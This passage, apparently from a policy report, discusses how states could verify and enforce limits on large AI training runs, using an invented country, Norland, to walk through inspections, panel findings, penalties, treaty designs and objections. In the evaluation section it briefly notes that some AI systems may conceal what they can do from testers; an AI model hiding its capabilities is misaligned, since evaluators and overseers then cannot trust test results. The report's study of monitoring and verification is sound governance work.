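Better equipment could narrow the gap. Chips could keep signed logs of their own work, which would give inspectors the most detail. But Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that hackers could defeat today's chip security, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device, but only as a schematic design. Sensors could also infer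 a chip's work from the electricity it draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when training was hidden in what was supposed to be ordinary service to users. The experiment is useful, but its scale is far smaller than that of a data centre with 145,000 chips.

Training compute is only a proxy for capability, so evaluators also have to test the models themselves. A test result means little unless the tested model is the one in use, and developers may fear that outside testers will steal their models. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips, could help with both problems. The developer and the evaluator each supply encrypted data, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved. It then digitally signs the result to confirm that the approved program produced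 it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this approach with Anthropic. But even a secure test can miss a dangerous ability, and some systems may conceal what they can do.

### Readiness, lead time and cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware. The other lead times in the table are rough estimates, not published figures, and assume that governments have already agreed to use the method.

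| Method | Maturity | Lead time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use, but poor at telling AI from other data centres | Under a year | Images and analysts |
| Power records | The records exist, but AI is hard to pick out | About a year | Access to utilities' data |
| Registering chips | Practical for new chips, incomplete for old ones | One to two years | Record-keeping and spot checks |
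| On-site inspection | Familiar from weapons treaties, new for AI | One to two years | Trained staff, risk to trade secrets |
| Power sensors and network taps | Experiments and designs | A few years | Equipment for every monitored site |
| Chips that report their own use | Partly available, not yet secure enough | Several years | Perhaps replacing chips |
| Outside capability tests | In use, usually with the developer's consent | Months | Experts and computing power |
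| Incident reports | In use, but uneven | Months | Investigators and computing power |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, with uncertain results | Months | Protection and rewards |
| National intelligence | In use | None | Risk of exposing sources |

Costs are harder to estimate than lead times because they depend on how many sites inspectors have to cover. If one visit costs $50,000 and every site gets one a year, inspecting the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW would cost about $17 million to $66 million a year, and inspecting the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion. Replacing hardware could cost more still. At $30,000 a chip, new chips for a single data centre with 145,000 of them would cost over $4 billion.

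Investigating incidents is cheap by comparison. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents and took a while to catch some of the agents' mistakes.

Using several detection methods together also helps. Three independent methods that each detect half of all breaches would together detect seven in eight, but methods that all rely on records the violator controls are not independent.

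Governments could start the technical work on verification before they agree on any limit. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank that assessed the letter, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify such an arrangement.

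Until better equipment exists, inspectors who can't tell what a group of chips is doing can have the power cut off and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable, because inspectors don't need to understand the software to know that a chip without power isn't training anything. States could therefore verify a halt at known data centres sooner than a rule that allows some work and forbids the rest. But a halt would also stop the lawful work those chips do, and it would do nothing about hidden chips.

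## What would a global enforcement mechanism need?

A global enforcement mechanism would need a procedure that leads from evidence of a breach to a penalty, because detecting a breach achieves little unless somebody acts on it. IAEA inspectors had exposed North Korea's false declaration by early 1993, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Norland, an invented country, has joined it. Another member suspects that a company in Norland is 20 days into a banned run that takes 100 days on about 145,000 chips. The table gives a timetable for stopping the run before the model is finished.

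| Day of the run | What happens | What the treaty must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A member accuses Norland | An agreed definition of a banned run |
| 27 | Inspectors enter the data centre | A right to inspect |
| 37 | A panel reports that the run is banned | An impartial finding |
| 42 | The treaty's council orders a halt | A decision rule |
| 45 | Norland's courts act against the company, or other members stop selling Norland chips | A penalty that someone will carry out |
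| Later | Norland regains its full rights | A way back |

A global enforcement mechanism would need to act much faster than existing treaties usually do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took about seven years to suspend Syria's voting rights. In that time, a company could finish its model and send copies abroad.

### From the alarm to the way back

Norland would probably begin by disputing the definition. Its company might have split the work into six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each starting from the model that the previous run produced. Each run is below the limit, but together they use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the treaty has to define which runs count as one. Both sides can at least measure computing power, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends it as a basis for clear benchmarks. Wagman also wants governments to agree on warning signs in advance, so that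 they don't have to argue during a crisis about what counts as suspicious.

Some alarms will have innocent causes. Norland could use a hotline to explain an unusual power load within hours, before anyone asks for an inspection. The law professor Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency mechanisms may be the most that countries can agree on while global rules take years.

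If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, inspectors need to enter quickly. The chemical weapons treaty lets a state keep them out of a site for up to 108 hours. Nerve agents can leave traces for much longer than that, but a data centre's operator can delete a log in seconds. Norland should therefore have to preserve all records from the moment it receives the request. The international lawyer Silja Vöneky, interviewed in Sonntagsblatt's *Für Hochrisiko-KI braucht es Haftungsregeln*, points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. Inspecting an AI company could reveal more sensitive information than inspecting most polar stations, so Norland may be tempted to refuse. The AI treaty has to count a refusal as a breach so that guilty states can't escape consequences by keeping inspectors out.

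Inspectors can establish what the chips did, and a separate panel can then decide whether that broke the treaty. At the IAEA, the governments on the Board of Governors make this judgment, so a state's allies can vote on whether it cheated. A panel of experts that excluded citizens of both Norland and its accuser would be harder to dismiss as political.

The council then has to act on the finding. Suppose 20 members may vote on the case and seven will support Norland whatever the evidence. If a penalty needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, the other 13 members can't impose one. But if the penalty follows automatically unless 14 members vote to stop it, Norland's seven supporters can't block it on their own.

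Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a ruling on a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. The United States got around this rule by blocking the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a losing country can stall a ruling by appealing. An AI treaty with a similar rule would need to protect appointments to its panel from the same tactic.

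Penalties put pressure on an offender only if the offender can end them. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions on Iraq should end if it met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction, which left Iraq with less reason to meet them. Norland should know from the start the conditions for ending its penalties, such as stopping the run, handing over the records, deleting the model and accepting extra inspections for two years.

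Deletion is the hardest condition to check because a model fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a bomb, but Norland can't prove that it has erased every copy of a model. Inspectors would have to keep looking for signs that someone in Norland was using the model or training it further, and members would have to restore Norland's rights without being certain that the model was gone.

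### What must exist before the first accusation

Engineers keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a treaty's limit on computing power will soon be too high. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numerical thresholds as guesses. It suggests that such details could be set outside the treaty, as the details of nuclear inspections are, so that members could change them without another ratification.

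Some treaties already let their parties update the rules without ratifying each change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for all parties if they fail to reach consensus. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's strictest list in November 2019, 20 months after someone used one in Salisbury, England.

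Twenty months may still be too slow for AI. If the computing power needed for a given model falls by two-thirds a year, it drops to about a sixth in that time. A technical committee could lower the limit at once and let governments reverse the decision later, but some states would then have to obey a limit they had voted against.

Norland also needs to know that inspectors won't steal its company's secrets. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for its own spying, as Iraq had long alleged. In Norland, inspectors could work only on equipment that stays at the site and take away only the answers to agreed questions. Norland could also reject particular inspectors in advance, as states can under the chemical weapons treaty, though not once an inspection has begun.

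Existing agencies give an idea of the cost. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends somewhat over €80 million a year. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of over €400 million, more than a third of which it spends on verification. Yearly visits to every data centre above 10 megawatts would cost up to $66 million and take an inspectorate roughly the size of the OPCW. Covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would cost about as much as the whole IAEA, or more. These figures may be too low, because people who understand large training runs can earn several times a UN salary at an AI company.

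The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. An AI inspectorate funded the same way would have to inspect its largest contributors. A levy on chips could make it more independent. A 0.1% levy on a $30,000 chip would be $30, so sales of five million chips a year would raise $150 million.

Finally, members need a policy on countries that never join, because the company could move from Norland to one of them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, and every UN member eventually joined. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar approach, in which a "Secure Chips Agreement" would support an international AI agency by controlling the spread of advanced chips.

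"Chips for Peace", a framework published by Lawfare, adds a reward for joining. Members would regulate their own developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. The reward matters because a country with little AI otherwise gains nothing obvious from joining a treaty against building more AI.

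### Who could lawfully punish Norland?

The Security Council has the widest powers. If it decides that the training run threatens international peace, it can order all UN members to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so any one of them could protect Norland. They can also veto sanctions against themselves, so the Council can't punish the United States or China. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation explains that the UN can address an issue only once its members agree enough about it.

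States can also act without the Council. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, summarised the law of state responsibility, which sets out what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. The Commission's articles, which courts often cite, let an injured state take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be unlawful but that the other state's breach excuses. Suppose a trade agreement obliges Canada to admit Norland's steel without tariffs. If Norland hosts a banned run, Canada could impose a tariff on the steel until Norland stops the run.

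Before taking a countermeasure, Canada must call on Norland to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and end when Norland complies. It can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. If Norland turns out to be innocent, Canada has broken the trade agreement without an excuse, so it would want an impartial finding before it acts.

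Under the Commission's articles, a breach can injure every party to a treaty if it radically changes the position of all of them. Disarmament is the standard example, because if one party rearms in secret, the others are less safe keeping their promises. A treaty that halts dangerous AI development would probably qualify for the same reason, so Canada could be legally "injured" by a computer program running in another country. For other red lines, such as a ban on social scoring, it's less clear that outside states could take countermeasures, and the drafters should specify in the treaty whether they can.

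Chip restrictions often need less justification. A state that has never promised to sell Norland chips can stop selling them, although WTO members would normally have to rely on a national security exception. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade to bring China into a mutual deal. The threat is credible in one respect because the United States has far more AI computing power than China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one, while the ownership figures in Foreign Affairs imply a ratio nearer seven to one. However, the United States has less left to withhold because it already controls chip exports.

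Norland's own courts could act against the company most directly, if Norland has passed a suitable law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would let the US government ask a court to block or halt the development, internal use or release of a dangerous system if other safeguards failed. Private citizens would have a harder time, because American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury, which is difficult when the feared disaster has never happened. Lawyers in Kang's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (2026) urge caution about suing to stop AI development before a disaster.

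A government can act quickly without a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two leading models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The episode suggests that a government could carry out the last step in Norland's timetable within days. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, and that legal scholars criticise such orders as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. An international body could not easily check whether the company had done enough to justify restoring access.

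### Five designs

The oldest of the five designs compared here comes from *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), in which the legal scholar Simon Chesterman imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would enforce red lines against weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. Industry standards would deal with most other risks, and states would remain the main enforcers.

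Chesterman draws on the history of nuclear control. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that a new international organisation control all atomic power, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted the plan and rejected it. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested instead that countries receive peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up seeking the bomb, and the IAEA followed four years later. An AI agency would need to offer a comparable incentive, which may be harder to find because many countries can already download capable models for free.

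The Carnegie Council framework described by Wallach and colleagues has five parts, and only the body with limited enforcement powers needs a treaty. Governments could start building the other four now: a technical organisation to track which rules and standards gain acceptance around the world, tools for certifying organisations, software for auditing AI systems, and the Global AI Observatory.

The 2025 draft superintelligence treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence. It covers the most steps in Norland's case because, besides limiting training, it provides for chip tracking and inspections and sets out what members may do to an offender. Members would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack facilities used to develop superintelligence,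 including those in states that never joined.

Norland arguably accepted that risk when it joined, but a state that never joined did not. International law allows force only with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. A strike on a hold-out would therefore probably be unlawful, and a strike on a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war.

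Two designs from late 2026 rely more on ordinary legal tools. Martin and Kelly set out their model of verifiable, audited constraints in Just Security. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that AI executives' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate the technology urgent. Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

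| Design | Steps it mainly serves | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's agency | Definition, inspection, finding | An agency like the IAEA enforces a few red lines | The IAEA itself depends on the Security Council for sanctions |
| Carnegie Council framework | Definition, finding, a limited penalty | Five linked parts, four of which need no treaty | The part with enforcement powers is the hardest to create |
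| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | All except perhaps the way back | Training limits, chip tracking, inspections and, as a last resort, force | The United States and China would have to lead it, and force could start a war |
| Martin and Kelly's model | Inspection, finding | Constraints that others can verify, report and audit | A government still has to act on a bad audit |
| Koh and Walton's agenda | Definition, the legal basis for a penalty | Urgent work in international law | New treaties bind only states that accept them |

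The designs in the table could be combined. Governments could use the technical parts of the Carnegie framework to draft definitions and train auditors, then hand both over to an agency like Chesterman's once they had agreed to create one. Meanwhile, Trager's standards body could put pressure on governments without needing a treaty. Even with the designs combined, nobody could punish a permanent member of the Security Council against its will.

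A commentary in UN Today argues that a comprehensive treaty is unrealistic, partly because AI is so hard to define and monitor that verification is nearly impossible. It describes a coalition of major powers that agree on thresholds, testing standards and incident reports as more promising. Its view of verification seems too pessimistic for limits on large training runs, since *Verification for International AI Governance* found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, but it is a fair warning about red lines on AI behaviour and secret uses.

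### Objections to a global enforcer

A body that could stop any large training run would have great power over an important technology. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, makes this argument against national licensing. He thinks no single licensing body could handle the range of risks from AI, and that industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on it. A global body would be even more attractive to anyone trying to capture it.

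Governments can limit the danger by giving the body a narrow task and dividing its powers. An inspectorate that checks only whether runs exceed a limit doesn't need to judge every risk from AI. If the inspectors, the panel and the council are separate, someone who gains control of only one can't order a halt alone. These safeguards would be much weaker under an international monopoly, in which a single body develops the most advanced AI for everyone. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that governments should reconsider this idea from the early nuclear age because monitoring would be less intrusive, though it might reduce national sovereignty.

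Inspectors and panels will also make mistakes. Suppose three experts judge Norland's case, each with a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. If two votes are enough to condemn, the panel condemns an innocent state about 3% of the time and clears a guilty one equally often. If all three must vote to condemn, wrongful findings fall to 0.1%, but the panel clears a guilty state 27% of the time. The treaty could let two experts order a temporary halt and require all three for sanctions.

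A mistaken halt would be expensive, but members could compensate for it. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 145,000 idle chips cost about $7 million a day, so a wrongful ten-day halt would cost about $70 million. The alternative to an impartial body may be worse. By early 2003, UN inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the IAEA had shown that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were forged. The United States and Britain invaded anyway and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

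AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that measures such as AI non-proliferation are more onerous and less effective than making society resilient to misuse. The argument is persuasive for many cyberattacks, because fixing vulnerable software protects people whichever model the attacker uses. It's less persuasive for a system that nobody can control, since it may not be clear what to fix in advance. Governments have reason to pay for resilience even if they sign a treaty, because it would also help with violations that inspectors miss.

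How much a training compute limit restricts useful AI depends heavily on where the limit is set. A limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP affects only very large training runs and leaves companies free to use existing models. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would affect far more developers, most of whom have no dangerous intentions, and would delay some medicines and other useful inventions.

Governments may also see inspections as a loss of sovereignty. Norland gave up some control when it joined, as states do when they accept nuclear inspectors, and it could leave. *Global Minds, Local Governance* proposes tiered rules, with international cooperation on the core issues and national flexibility on the rest. An enforcement treaty could likewise cover a few dangers that cross borders and leave matters such as copyright to each country. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Norland would still have to accept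 new limits set by a committee or leave the treaty.

### When the accused is a great power

If the suspected data centre were in the United States or China instead of Norland, the timetable would probably fail at the penalty stage. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that a tribunal in The Hague unanimously rejected China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea in a case brought by the Philippines. China called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" and increased its pressure on its neighbours. Similarly, after the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

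*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If advanced AI is such a technology, there is little precedent for the United States and China restricting its development.

When equally powerful states make a treaty, the usual penalty for breaking it is that the other side stops complying too. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors check. No outside body could punish either of them. The United States accused Russia of a breach in 2014, spent five years trying to change its behaviour, and left the treaty in 2019. The threat to leave had helped keep the missiles out of service for decades, but leaving ended the ban instead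 of restoring it.

The same threat of withdrawal could support an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing if each could detect cheating in time to respond. An impartial finding would still help, because it would make a false accusation harder to use as an excuse for leaving. But if one side could finish a decisive system before the other noticed, the other would gain little from being free to resume its own work.

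### Starting without the United States or China

Other countries could build most of the procedure without either power. They could agree on definitions, inspect each other's large data centres and write the penalties into national law. Those laws would also cover some American companies, because Norwegian law applies to any data centre in Norway, whoever owns it. Members could prevent a developer from moving a run to their territory after its own country had stopped it. They could also make safety tests a condition of selling in their markets, as LaForge and Orr propose.

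National AI safety institutes could supply some of the staff. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a set amount of computing power. A network of institutes would oversee audits of models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Member countries could give this power to their own institutes and recognise each other's audits, so that companies would not have to repeat the same test in several countries.

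They could practise on cases like Norland's before a serious one occurs. A joint team could inspect a volunteer's data centre, try to find a training run the operator had hidden, and measure how often it raised a false alarm. If the United States and China later wanted an agreement, they could adopt procedures that had already worked, and perhaps hire inspectors neither side had trained.

But American and Chinese companies own about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, much of it in their own countries. Members could investigate harm that a system in either country caused abroad, and restrict trade with whoever was responsible, but they would have no right to enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia and no way to order a halt there.
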